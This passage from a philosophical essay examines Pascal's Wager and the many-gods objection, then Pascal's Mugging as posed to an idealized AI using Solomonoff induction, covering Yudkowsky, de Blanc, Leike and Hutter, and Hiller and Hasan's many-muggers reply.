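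Peter gives universalism, the view that everyone goes to heaven, a probability of 20 percent. Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam get 3 percent each and Christianity 1 percent. Every heaven is worth 10 units of happiness a year. The Mormon and Hindu hells cost 10 units a year, and the Muslim and Christian hells cost 20. Multiplying by the probabilities gives these yearly figures:

| Peter chooses | Universalism true | Mormonism true | Hinduism true | Islam true | Christianity true | Total |
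|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mormonism | +2 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Hinduism | +2 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Islam | +2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Christianity | +2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any of the others | +2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Peter should choose Islam. He finds it no more probable than Mormonism or Hinduism, but its hell is worse, so he has more to gain by avoiding that hell. Jackson and Rogers do not mind that the argument favors Islam over Christianity, since they aim to show that infinite consequences deserve attention, whichever religion that supports.

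The bidding war that worried Duncan also arises in this example. If Peter thought that a year in the Christian hell had a disutility of 100 units, Christianity would move from fourth place to first, with 0.9 against 0.7 for Islam, although its probability would still be 1 percent. Under Jackson and Rogers' limit on what a person can feel in a moment, a religion cannot win if its probability is too low, but a sect can still improve its position by describing a worse hell.

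### Tests built into the act of wagering

Pasternack thinks that defenders of the wager concede too much when they appeal to tradition or simplicity, which are not part of the wager itself. He looks instead for conditions that anyone who wagers has already accepted, and finds four.

The first requirement is that a god must treat everyone who makes the same choice alike. Trickster gods such as Loki might save one devotee and reject the next on a whim, so Pasternack would put question marks in the table in place of their rewards. This rules out a god whose behavior you can't predict at all, but not one who saves half his followers by tossing a coin, because the calculation can include a one-half chance of heaven.

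A god's rewards must also depend on what people choose. Universalism fails this test, although early Christian writers such as Origen and Gregory of Nyssa held versions of it. Pasternack calls it "a wasted bet", and he is clearly right, because, like Duncan's inclusive god, it adds the same amount to every row (2 units in Peter's table).

The third condition is that choosing a god must not undermine the reasoning that led you to choose him. Suppose Descartes's evil deceiver runs the afterlife and rewards believers. If you choose him, you accept that someone is corrupting your arithmetic, including the arithmetic you used to choose him. Pasternack thinks the same problem arises if the purple-slipper god is just. Slippers would then be the most important thing in life, and if you were that wrong about value, you could hardly trust your judgment that heaven is worth having.

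If the purple-slipper god is unjust instead, he meets all three conditions, and so does an endless series of gods who each demand a slightly different shade of purple. To exclude them, Pasternack appeals to Immanuel Kant's argument that practical reasoning presupposes a world in which happiness ultimately matches moral worth. A god who damns good people because of their footwear violates that presupposition. Pasternack says this step works only if Kant or someone like him is right.

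Even if Kant is right, the last two conditions threaten Pascal's God as well. To many non-believers, damning a kind person for an honest mistake about Christ looks as unjust as damning her over slippers. Either their sense of value is badly wrong, or the punishment is unjust and Kant's condition excludes the god who inflicts it. Pasternack says that the worth of traditional requirements, such as faith in Christ, is either conventionally accepted or can be explained by further theology. But then the non-believer must rely on convention and theology, which the tests were supposed to do without.

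The skeptic-favoring god meets these criteria rather well. He treats all honest skeptics alike, his rewards depend on what people do, he doesn't oppose reasoning, and respect for evidence isn't a petty demand. Pasternack rightly argues that nobody can sincerely choose a god who forbids wagering, because choosing him by a wager breaks his rule, but a person can still earn this god's reward by never wagering. Being a god nobody can bet on doesn't make him any less likely to exist, so he still belongs among the possibilities that could make a bet on Christianity go wrong.

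Pasternack admits that his rebuttal is incomplete. He aims to weaken the objection enough that critics have to check each god they invent before using it. His argument excludes the deceiver and some of the tricksters, but not the rival that Pascal most needed to exclude.

### Beliefs that settle, and beliefs that don't

Bartha asks for these repeated adjustments because of what happens after somebody accepts the Wager. Under the Wager, you should act in ways that make you more likely to believe. As long as some doubt remains, you face the same choice again with new probabilities. In *Many gods, many wagers* (2012), he models this with the replicator dynamics, equations that biologists use to describe how a type of organism spreads when it does better than average. In Bartha's version the competitors are wagers on different gods, and a set of probabilities is acceptable only if the process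 leaves it unchanged.

In the example of the jealous god and the very nice god, each round multiplies a god's probability by the chance that a bet on him succeeds, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If a Christian-favoring, a Muslim-favoring and a skeptic-favoring god each start at one third, each bet has a one-in-three chance of success, so the probabilities stay the same and the assignment passes. But if one god had even a slight lead, he would again end up close to certain.

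You can therefore use the test to reject some probability assignments that look reasonable at first, but not to decide whether one third was the right starting probability. That depends partly on how you divided up the gods.

### One Christian god or three

The philosopher J. L. Mackie's list of rivals to Pascal's God put the Anabaptists and the Mormons beside Sunni Muslims and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. Some of these are religions and some are branches of one, which matters when we assign probabilities. As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose we divide the Christian-favoring god among the three gods above into a Catholic, an Orthodox and a Protestant one. If we again give every god on the list the same probability, each of the five gets one fifth.

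The answer now depends on whom the three Christian gods save. The last column shows the result of dividing the original one third among them instead.

| Chance of heaven | One Christian god | Three, each saving all Christians | Three, each saving only its own church | The same, sharing the original third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a member of one church | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| For a Muslim | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
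| For a non-believer | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

With no new evidence for or against Christianity, a Christian can be as likely as everyone else to reach heaven, three times as likely, or only a third as likely. Bartha's process would magnify the difference. If the three gods save all Christians, their combined probability rises from 60 percent to about 82 percent after one round and about 98 percent after two. If each saves only its own church, the five equal probabilities don't change.

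The same thing can happen to Peter, whose table lists Mormonism separately from Christianity. Suppose he decided that the Mormon and Christian gods each save both Mormons and Christians. If Mormonism were true, a Christian would then gain 0.3 a year instead of losing 0.3, and Christianity's total would rise from 0.9 to 1.5, the same as Islam's.

Assigning probability by number of adherents would stop a religion from gaining probability by splitting, since a schism doesn't add adherents. But those numbers reflect birth rates and conquests as well as evidence, and most people learned their religion from their parents, so their beliefs are not independent pieces of evidence. In the year 40 this method would have given Christianity almost no probability. It would also give none to the skeptic-favoring god, because nobody worships him, so it in effect brings back Jordan's rule about tradition.

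Counting religions by their sacred texts works no better. It is unclear whether the four Gospels count once or four times, and the people who decided which texts belonged in the Bible already had views about God. Catholics and Protestants also share most of their scripture but disagree about salvation, so counting texts doesn't separate groups that belong in different rows of the table.

Doctrine is the best basis for deciding which religions to list separately, provided that it means doctrine about what people receive for how they live. If two gods give the same reward for every way of life open to you, you can merge their columns and add their probabilities without changing any expected utility. If they treat even one of those ways of life differently, merging them can change the answer. This rule follows from the calculation, so believers and non-believers can both accept it. The probabilities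 still have to come from evidence, and the rule excludes giving each column an equal probability just because it is a column.

The rule can also separate versions of a religion that share a name. A woman might give Christianity a probability of 20 percent, with 15 percent for a Christian God who would save everyone and 5 percent for one who would save only Christians. Only the 5 percent gives her a reason to become a Christian. If she gives 6 percent to a god who favors skeptics, and no other god affects the choice, she has a better chance of heaven if she stays a skeptic, even though she finds Christianity more than three times as probable as that god.

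## A threat from outside the Matrix, put to a machine with a fixed prior

Most rules for shortening the list of gods either keep the god who favors skeptics or rely on opinions that a non-believer doesn't share. One alternative is to leave nothing off the list. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives each a probability before any evidence is seen. In an October 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what would happen if someone tried to mug an AI that reasoned roughly this way.

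In his example a stranger says, in effect, "Give me five dollars, or I'll use my magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people." The threat assumes that our world is a computer simulation and that the stranger is in contact with whoever runs it.

The carets are a notation for very large numbers, which Yudkowsky takes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. 3^3 is 27, as usual. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. Adding one more caret gives 3^^^^3, which is far larger still.

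### Why big numbers are cheap

Solomonoff induction treats a hypothesis as a program that generates observations. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting, the complexity prior, is a mathematical form of Occam's razor. For most purposes, a hypothesis has a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where *K*, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program for it. Evidence then shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predicted it well.

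Yudkowsky accepts that the stranger's claim is extremely improbable on this prior. "Magic powers from outside the Matrix" is a short phrase in English, but a program would have to spell out what it means. If that takes 1,000 bits, the claim's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is far smaller than the one in 10 quadrillion that Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger.

But the program can specify the number of victims in very few bits, because it needs only a rule for computing 3^^^^3, not the digits. If an extra caret adds ten bits to the program, going from 3^^^3 victims to 3^^^^3 divides the weight by 1,024 and multiplies the number of victims by a factor far too large to write out. Yudkowsky imagines a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

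Bostrom's mugging raised the question of how fast a probability should fall as the promised payoff grows. With the complexity prior, the answer depends on the number the mugger picks. Most large numbers have no pattern, so a program that outputs one has to include its digits, which takes at least about log₂ *N* bits for a number close to *N*. Its weight is at most about 1/*N*, which offsets the size of the threat. A number that a short rule can generate can have a much larger weight. A mugger who understood the AI would therefore threaten 3^^^^3 people rather than a patternless number of about the same size.

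The prior also ignores how long a program runs and how much memory it needs. Yudkowsky considers penalizing programs for this, which would count heavily against simulating 3^^^^3 people. He calls it a "hack that solves the problem" and doubts that it is true. The same penalty would favor the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies. (A leverage penalty, which lowers the prior of hypotheses on which one person can affect vast numbers of others, is a separate proposal.)

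### What remains after the rivals cancel

The complexity prior seems to settle the comparison set. It includes every computable god and every computable mugger, and it weights each by program length. The purple-slipper god is included too, though a more exact shade of purple takes extra bits to specify. Dividing a religion into three columns does not by itself make it more probable.

Yudkowsky thinks the original Wager fails once enough possible gods are considered. He cites "an Allah for every Christ" and a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, and says it is easy to argue that their rewards cancel because all are infinite. As Oppy pointed out, infinite payoffs don't cancel like that. But Yudkowsky's main point is about finite payoffs, which can be subtracted from one another.

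Let *p* be the probability that 3^^^^3 people die if the AI keeps its money, and *q* the probability that they die if it pays. The probability *q* covers, among other things, a stranger who kills only when somebody gives in to him. If each death counts equally and without limit, paying is better when

(*p* − *q*) × 3^^^^3 > the value of five dollars, measured in lives.

This has the same form as Duncan's comparison between two gods who offer the same heaven, with the five dollars in place of free Sundays. If *p* is larger than *q* by 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the AI should pay, even if the price is everything on Earth. If *q* is larger by the same amount, it should refuse, whatever it loses by refusing. Unless the two probabilities are almost exactly equal, the AI's choice depends on which is larger.

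*p* and *q* could match if the leading hypotheses on each side had programs of equal length and the contributions from longer programs also balanced, but nothing in the prior makes those contributions balance.

Yudkowsky says he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. Most people would assume the stranger wants easy money and think no more about it. An AI that simply carries out the calculation has no such reaction. Yudkowsky would like to give it one, but he admits he can't say what rule his own reaction follows, or even prove the reaction is correct.

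### Mugging yourself

The mugging may not need a stranger. In *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, an online discussion, a commenter called Kindly says that if you are vulnerable to the mugging, you "can mug yourself just fine without my help". Kindly points out that readers can already assign some probability to Kindly torturing an enormous number of simulated people. A few familiar, easily written sentences demanding $5 hardly change that probability.

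Another commenter replies that the change doesn't have to be large. With 3^^^3 lives at stake, a change of one in a googolplex would be enough. A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros, and a googol is 10¹⁰⁰. A hypothesis has a weight that small only if its shortest program is more than three googol bits long, and the program for the stranger's threat is much shorter than that.

Kindly answers that a change of one in a googolplex decides the matter only if the probabilities were already balanced to within one in a googolplex. If they weren't, some imbalance was controlling the decision before the stranger spoke. This seems right, and it makes the problem worse. The AI might ignore the mugger only because some other enormous and improbable payoff already controls its decision.

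A third commenter illustrates this with a god who tortures people forever for stealing from the cookie jar. The existence of monotheistic religions is slight evidence for such a god. An AI probably shouldn't destroy all cookie jars on that basis, since there is no reason to think that this particular hypothesis would outweigh all the others. But some hypothesis would, and the AI would act on that one, however strange the resulting action.

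A policy of never giving in to threats doesn't help here, because nobody has made a threat. The same commenter suspects that people reject the original mugging partly because they have evolved to dislike being cheated. If so, the feeling that paying is absurd may be weak evidence about the version without a mugger.

### When the calculation has no answer

The AI's calculation may lead it to pay the stranger, but it can also fail altogether and give no decision. Peter de Blanc, one of three people with whom Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem in 2006, showed this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). The paper considers an agent in an environment that takes a whole number as input and returns another. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one.

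De Blanc makes these assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Each of these has a positive probability, and a computable rule gives a positive lower limit for it. The complexity prior satisfies this condition.
- The agent's utility depends on the number that comes out. It has no limit in size, and it is always at least as large, ignoring its sign, as some computable function that also has no limit.

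He then proves that the expected utility of the new input does not converge, meaning that the sum never settles on a finite value.

The proof starts by numbering all the programs. Let *B*(*j*) be the largest output that any of the programs up to number *j* produces on the new input, ignoring programs that never finish. *B* overtakes every computable function infinitely often. If it didn't, some computable function *F* would always be larger than *B*. But some program finds its own number, *m*, and outputs *F*(*m*), so *B*(*m*) is at least *F*(*m*), which contradicts the assumption that *F* is always larger.

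De Blanc next takes the program that produces *B*(*j*) and turns it into a hypothesis that fits all the past results and then delivers a utility of size *B*(*j*) or more. The conversion is mechanical, so a computable function *r*(*j*) limits how improbable the new hypothesis can be. Its probability is at least 1/*r*(*j*). Because *r* is computable, *B*(*j*) reaches or exceeds it infinitely often, and each time

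probability × utility ≥ (1 / *r*(*j*)) × *r*(*j*) = 1 in size.

A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge. If the terms are all positive, the sum is infinite, and if their signs are mixed, it may have no value.

Hájek and Jackson found it hard to see what the result of the mugger's calculation would be once every possibility was included. Under de Blanc's assumptions, there is no result, because the sum does not converge. The stranger's threat is a single term in that sum, and however many hypotheses you have included, there are always later terms at least as large as 1, so you can't stop there and trust the total.

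A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility is unbounded in both directions, in a way that a program can detect, every policy has an undefined expected utility. De Blanc questions the theorem's assumption that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives, which is like caring about seeing your family instead of caring about your family. Because of this assumption, the theorem does not directly cover Yudkowsky's example, where the victims live outside anything the AI will ever observe. When utility depends on things the agent cannot observe, de Blanc says, whether expected utility is defined depends on the utility function.

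De Blanc lists several ways out. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, but then someone must again decide which ones to leave out. Its utility function could also be uncomputable. De Blanc's example, which values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity, is unbounded but still yields finite expected utilities, though complexity is an odd thing to want. He thinks bounded utility may be the simplest approach. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) likewise guarantees an optimal policy through a continuity condition that implies bounded utility.

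### The choice of programming language

The complexity prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length, although so far it has looked like a single, fixed set of probabilities. A hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits in one language might take 1,012 in another, and Solomonoff induction does not specify which language to use.

The difference has a limit, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates with Lisp and Python. If you can write a Lisp interpreter in Python, you can run any Lisp program in Python by putting the interpreter in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length, so the shortest Python program for any output is at most that much longer than the shortest Lisp program. The same holds in the other direction, with a Python interpreter written in Lisp. If the longer of the two interpreters is *c* bits long, the complexity of any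 output differs between the two languages by at most *c* bits.

Each bit halves the weight, so a difference of *c* bits changes the weight by a factor of up to 2ᶜ, which is a little over a million when *c* is 20. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, and a practical interpreter is much longer. The odds between two hypotheses can change by a factor of up to 4ᶜ, because one program can get longer while the other gets shorter.

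Here is an invented example in which the two languages never differ by more than 12 bits.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Paying saves the 3^^^^3 people | 1,000 bits | 1,012 bits |
| Paying kills the 3^^^^3 people | 1,010 bits | 1,002 bits |
| Odds | 1,024 to 1 that paying saves them | 1,024 to 1 that paying kills them |

If these were the only hypotheses that mattered, an AI using the first language would give up everything it had to pay the stranger. An AI with the same evidence and utility function, but using the second language, would give up everything to avoid paying him.

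The constant does much less harm when the aim is prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that when Solomonoff induction predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, changing the language changes the limit on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Over a long sequence, that difference hardly matters. The AI facing the stranger makes one decision and may never find out whether anyone died, so later evidence can't correct the language's bias.

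One response is to trust only the results that hold in every language. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this approach in a theory built on Solomonoff induction, where the role of the language is played by a universal machine, which can run any program. The theory counts only predictions that do not depend on the choice of machine. This restriction is sensible for a theory, but it means that the theory does not determine whether the AI in the example should pay.

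### A prior that punishes disobedience

Leike and Hutter asked how much a bad choice of language could harm an agent. They studied AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which uses a complexity prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They found that AIXI could have no guarantee like the one for prediction.

Leike and Hutter's most striking example is the "dogmatic prior". For any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, they construct a prior that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it goes to "hell" and receives no reward from then on. All the other computable environments still have positive weight. But the agent keeps to the policy unless it expects almost no further reward from doing so, because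 otherwise it has too much to lose.

The agent never discovers its mistake, because as long as it obeys, the environment that contains hell produces the same observations as the usual mixture of environments. In one of the paper's examples, AIXI keeps using a method that predicts a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, even though random guessing would get half of them right.

Such a language need not look far-fetched if you judge it only by the length of an interpreter. To make the agent obey whenever it expects obedience to earn more than a millionth of the maximum reward, Leike and Hutter need a language in which running ordinary programs takes only about 20 extra bits. An interpreter for that language, written in an ordinary one, also has to describe the policy, so it needs fewer bits when the policy is simple.

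This result is in some ways more serious than Yudkowsky's. It involves no threat from a stranger and no large payoffs, since every reward lies between 0 and 1. Capping utility therefore can't remove the dependence on language, though it does limit the loss from a mistake.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) surveys these results. It accepts that some priors prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and says that exploration can ease the problem. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as though it were true. An agent with a dogmatic prior would then sometimes depart from its policy and find that doing so does not lead to hell.

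Exploration works when the agent can see the result and survive it. Leike and Hutter warn that an exploring agent may have to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The AI could refuse to pay the stranger and wait to see what happens, but the 3^^^^3 people are outside its world, so seeing nothing happen would be no evidence that they had survived.

### Agreeing on a language

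It would help if one language were the natural choice. Leike and Hutter describe the physicist Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one. He imagined moving at random between universal machines, with moves more likely when the interpreter is shorter, and tried to calculate the long-run share of time spent on each machine, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only languages that have a short interpreter in some reference language, but then somebody has to choose the reference language.

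*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone settle on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option people can converge on because it stands out. People could still write in their favorite languages and use interpreters to translate. According to the paper, the exact choice of machine makes little difference if the machines that matter all have short interpreters.

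This is reasonable for the theorems it is meant to serve, where a small constant only loosens a limit slightly. It helps less with the stranger, because in the table above, moving each program by five bits would erase the difference between the hypotheses, and moving each by six would reverse it. Agreement would ensure that everyone's AI gave the same answer, but it would give no reason to think the answer was correct.

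Averaging over all the languages would still amount to choosing one, because you would have to choose a weight for each. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that every mixture of this kind is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction on some universal machine.

Even with an agreed language, nobody can compute Solomonoff induction exactly. Yudkowsky's AI uses a "bounded analogue" of it, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines how well approximations predict. A good approximation makes little extra error on average when environments are weighted by the prior. In a single environment, however, the worst-case extra error grows in proportion to 1 divided by the environment's prior probability, which is a factor of roughly 10³⁰¹ for an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe.

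The result concerns errors in prediction, so it doesn't establish how far such an AI would misjudge the stranger's honesty. But it does imply that a good average record is very weak evidence of how the AI would perform in a world where the stranger was telling the truth. The approximation could be excellent almost everywhere and still be badly wrong in that world, which has nearly all the influence on the calculation that determines what the AI does.

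## One mugger or many: the reply that rival offers cancel

The AI in Yudkowsky's example weighs every hypothesis that a program can express, whereas a man in an alley considers only a few, and the mugger chooses most of them. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, think the offer looks so good because the man considers so few possibilities. Their many-muggers reply is that refusing the mugger could also bring equally large payoffs, which he doesn't mention, and that these possibilities cancel his offer. They present the reply in a dialogue that continues Bostrom's, and their Pascal first tries to save his wallet by choosing his probabilities more carefully.

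### Pascal supplies a formula

Bostrom's Pascal lost his wallet after naming one probability for any promise the mugger might make. The new Pascal won't do that. Whatever figure he names, the mugger can promise enough to outweigh it, and Pascal compares this to a contest to say the higher number, which the person who goes second always wins. The mugger asks instead for a formula that gives a probability for each size of promise. Pascal offers

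1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

as the chance that the mugger would deliver *x* days of bliss if he promised them. For a single day this is about one in a billion. A promise of *x* days then has an expected value of *x* / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)) days, which gets closer to a millionth of a day as *x* grows but never reaches it. In Bostrom's story the wallet is worth a whole day, so no promise is big enough.

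The mugger next asks what his offer is worth before he has said how many days he will promise. Pascal guesses a one-half chance that he will promise one day, a one-quarter chance of two days and, in general, a chance of 1/2ⁿ that he will promise *n* days. Adding up the terms for every *n* from 1 upwards gives

Σ *n* / (2ⁿ × 10⁶ × (*n* + 1,000)) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹ days,

or less than a fifth of a millisecond of bliss. (The paper prints 1 × 10⁻⁹. In the terms that matter *n* is tiny beside 1,000, so the total is close to Σ *n*/2ⁿ, which equals 2, divided by a billion.)

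Then the mugger's Boss walks into the alley. She says that if the mugger was going to promise *x* days, 2ˣ other people just like him are silently promising Pascal the same. The mugger presumes that each of them is at least as likely to deliver as he is, so every term has to be multiplied by 2ⁿ. This cancels the 2ⁿ in the denominator and leaves

Σ *n* / (10⁶ × (*n* + 1,000)).

These terms approach a millionth of a day each rather than shrinking, and since there are infinitely many of them, their total grows without limit. It passes the value of the wallet after a little over a million terms. Pascal gives the Boss's story only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but even after dividing by that number, the total passes one day after about 10²⁴ terms.

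Pascal recognizes the trick from a trip to St. Petersburg, where he paid a million rubles to play a famous game. The house tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays 2ⁿ rubles if *n* heads came first. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds half a ruble to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite, but Pascal won four rubles. Hiller and Hasan think the mugging is the deeper problem. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St. Petersburg game by arguing that anyone who offers it is lying about having an unlimited bank. The mugger doesn't have to show Pascal a bank, because the calculation requires only some chance that he can pay. His offer is also available everywhere, since you could imagine that the next person you talk to secretly works for the Boss and hand over your wallet for that reason.

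Pascal tries a new formula, 1 / (10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)), which falls much faster. He also divides by 10 quadrillion because the story is so unlikely. Even with the extra muggers, the total is then about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ days (the paper prints 1 × 10⁻²⁵). But he admits that he picked the formula because it lets him keep his wallet, and the Boss could answer it by bringing 4ˣ muggers instead of 2ˣ, which would make the total grow without limit again.

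He concludes that he has four options, all of them bad:

- He can give every promise at least some fixed probability, in which case the mugger promises enough to outweigh it.
- He can let the probability fall at the same rate as the promise grows, in which case the Boss turns the offer into something like the St. Petersburg game.
- He can make the probability fall exponentially faster and choose a new formula each time the Boss changes her story, which is ad hoc.
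- He can refuse to give any probabilities. But then he has no good reason to give them for anything else.

Pascal may be giving up on formulas too soon. When 2ˣ muggers each promise *x* days, the group is promising *x* × 2ˣ days. If Pascal applied his first formula to that total, the offer would again be worth less than a millionth of a day, however many muggers the Boss brought. Each mugger would become less believable as the number of muggers grew, roughly as in the second formula. The earlier argument about splitting a demand for $20 into pennies supports this, since the answer shouldn't depend on how many people share out the same promise. But Pascal still has no reason to expect probabilities to fall at this rate, other than wanting to keep his wallet.

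### Rewards for refusing

A stranger then asks how anyone knows that the other people in the alley are working with the mugger. Suppose Pascal turns down 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, and the next person in line gives him exactly that many days because he turned them down. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has relied on Pascal's reluctance to give any possible event a probability of zero. Expected utility compares what might happen if Pascal pays with what might happen if he doesn't, and so far Pascal has considered remote rewards only for paying.

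Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" when a person has taken it into account in making the decision. The person doesn't have to have thought about it individually. Pascal never pictured a promise of exactly 8,413 days, but his formula covered it. This differs from psychological salience, which depends on what catches a person's attention, though people tend to leave whatever they haven't noticed out of their calculations. On this account, the mugger's trick is to make the remote rewards for paying salient without mentioning the equal rewards for refusing.

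To show that the rewards are equal, Pascal first suggests that every scenario that breaks the laws of nature has the same minimal probability. The mugger objects that some of these scenarios are combinations of others, so they can't all be equally likely. For example, it must be less likely that he has magical powers and owns a dragon than that he has magical powers. The stranger therefore proposes a more careful version, in which you can match the remote outcomes of paying one to one with remote outcomes of refusing that have the same probability and reward, and then ignore both sets.

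The outcomes in a pair can be different events. The wallet is more likely to grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over. But if Pascal keeps the wallet, it might fly into Pascal's own sink, and for all anyone can tell that is just as likely. The mugger replies that his sink is probably bigger. The reply is a joke, but with any such difference the two outcomes would no longer match.

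In the notation of the previous section, *p* is now the probability of the vast reward if Pascal pays and *q* the probability of the same reward if he refuses. If the two are equal, *p* − *q* is zero, and multiplying it by any number of days still gives zero. The only remaining difference between paying and refusing is the loss of the wallet, so Pascal keeps it.

### Why this is not discounting

Small-probability discounting treats any probability below some threshold as zero. The mugger accuses Pascal of doing this, and Pascal denies it. He gives the example of driving his car, whose emissions have a slight chance of making the world worse and an even smaller chance of making it better. The chance of benefit doesn't fully cancel the risk, so he should count the risk, however small it is. He still drives because he has to get to work.

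So Hiller and Hasan ignore a possibility only if its probability is small and there is a matching possibility on the other side. They apply the same reasoning to the danger that the mugger will knock Pascal out. Stepping back makes that less likely at every moment, and standing still has no compensating advantage, so Pascal steps back.

Discounting can reverse a correct comparison because it removes something from the calculation even if something on the other side balances it. Pairing can't do this in a finite comparison because it takes equal amounts from both sides. But you can pair only if you know that a match exists, while discounting requires no knowledge of the other side.

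That requirement limits where the reply applies. Hiller and Hasan discuss an argument by Dylan Balfour that expected utility theory would have us devote even our smallest decisions to the welfare of people in the far future. They say their reply answers him only where the tiny risks to future people are symmetrical. They believe at least some of these risks are, but don't argue for this in the paper.

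Pascal also wonders whether the reply applies to the St. Petersburg game. The chance of fifty heads in a row is about one in a quadrillion. If he saw it happen, he would be more worried that he had gone mad, or was living in a faulty simulation, than excited about his winnings. In a world that strange, perhaps he would be just as likely to get the prize whatever the coin did. The dialogue doesn't develop this thought, but it is promising. If it is right, tossing the coin adds nothing to his chance of the largest prizes, which make the expected winnings infinite.

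### Reversing the story

One way to check for a matching possibility is to keep the consequence and swap the acts. Helping an old woman across the road could set off a chain of accidents that brings a dictator to power in the next century, but so could walking past her. Unless the first possibility is more plausible than the second, the two cancel, and you can help her for the usual reasons.

In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2017) reasons similarly about gods and simulations. He assigns about a 1 percent probability to being radically mistaken about the world, for instance because he is dreaming or living in a short-lived simulation. When he is otherwise exactly torn between weeding his garden and reading Borges, that probability is enough to make him choose Borges, since the world may not last long enough for him to enjoy a tidy garden. In his illustrative figures, reading scores 2.995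 and weeding 2.980.

If a 1 percent chance can decide what Schwitzgebel should do, one might ask whether a chance of one in 10⁵⁰ can too. Whoever runs the simulation might, for example, give him 10⁵⁰ lifetimes of pleasure for pulling up the weeds. Schwitzgebel answers that his probabilities for such rewards and punishments are "approximately symmetrical and canceling", because for every being who rewards weeding he can imagine one who punishes it. He sees no reason to take the differences between these probabilities seriously.

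The reversal is convincing here because nothing connects weeding with eternal pleasure. But approximate cancellation is not enough. A one-in-10⁵⁰ chance of 10⁵⁰ lifetimes of pleasure has an expected value of one lifetime. If an equally generous being who rewards reading were 1 percent less probable, weeding would be ahead by a hundredth of a lifetime. Those several months of expected pleasure would easily outweigh the pleasure of an afternoon reading Borges.

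Schwitzgebel relies on more than symmetry. He doubts that 10²⁰ years of bliss would be 10²⁰ times as valuable as one year. He is also loss averse, meaning that he will give up a remote chance of a huge gain to avoid an almost certain loss. Given both, a rough balance may be enough. Hiller and Hasan can't use either, because they stipulate that their Pascal is not loss averse, and he values every extra day as much as the last, as Bostrom's Pascal does.

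Their Pascal therefore needs the two probabilities to be nearly equal. With Bostrom's figures, the mugger's offer has an expected value of 100 days, and the wallet is worth one day. Refusing is better only if an equal reward for refusing is more than 99 percent as probable as the reward for paying. If the mugger promised a thousand times as many days and Pascal thought him no less likely to deliver, that threshold would rise to 99.999 percent.

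### What the mugger's word is worth

The mugger objects that he is standing in the alley and has given his word, while the rewards for refusing are idle speculation. He has a point, because his story is harder to reverse than the one about the old woman. To reverse it, we have to imagine a possible but odd person who asks for a wallet, promises bliss in return, and then gives the bliss only to people who said no.

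Suppose two kinds of being can grant bliss, one that rewards people who pay and one that rewards people who refuse, and Pascal thinks them equally probable before anyone speaks. If the kind that rewards payment is ten times as likely as the other to make the mugger's speech, then hearing the speech makes that kind ten times as probable as the other. Ordinary con men make the speech too, which keeps both probabilities tiny but doesn't change their ratio. At Bostrom's figures, a ratio of 1.02 would be enough to make Pascal pay.

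Hiller and Hasan reply that the reward for refusing need not come from someone who announces it. It could come from a bystander, or from nobody in particular. They add in a footnote that a being with such vast powers would hardly need a wallet, so the request itself makes the promise less credible.

Both replies weaken the mugger's case, but neither shows that the rival offers cancel exactly, as Pascal needs them to. As with Yudkowsky's AI, a slight difference in either direction would outweigh everything else at stake. The stranger more or less concedes this when he says that if the two totals are not equal, "then maybe he should take your offer".

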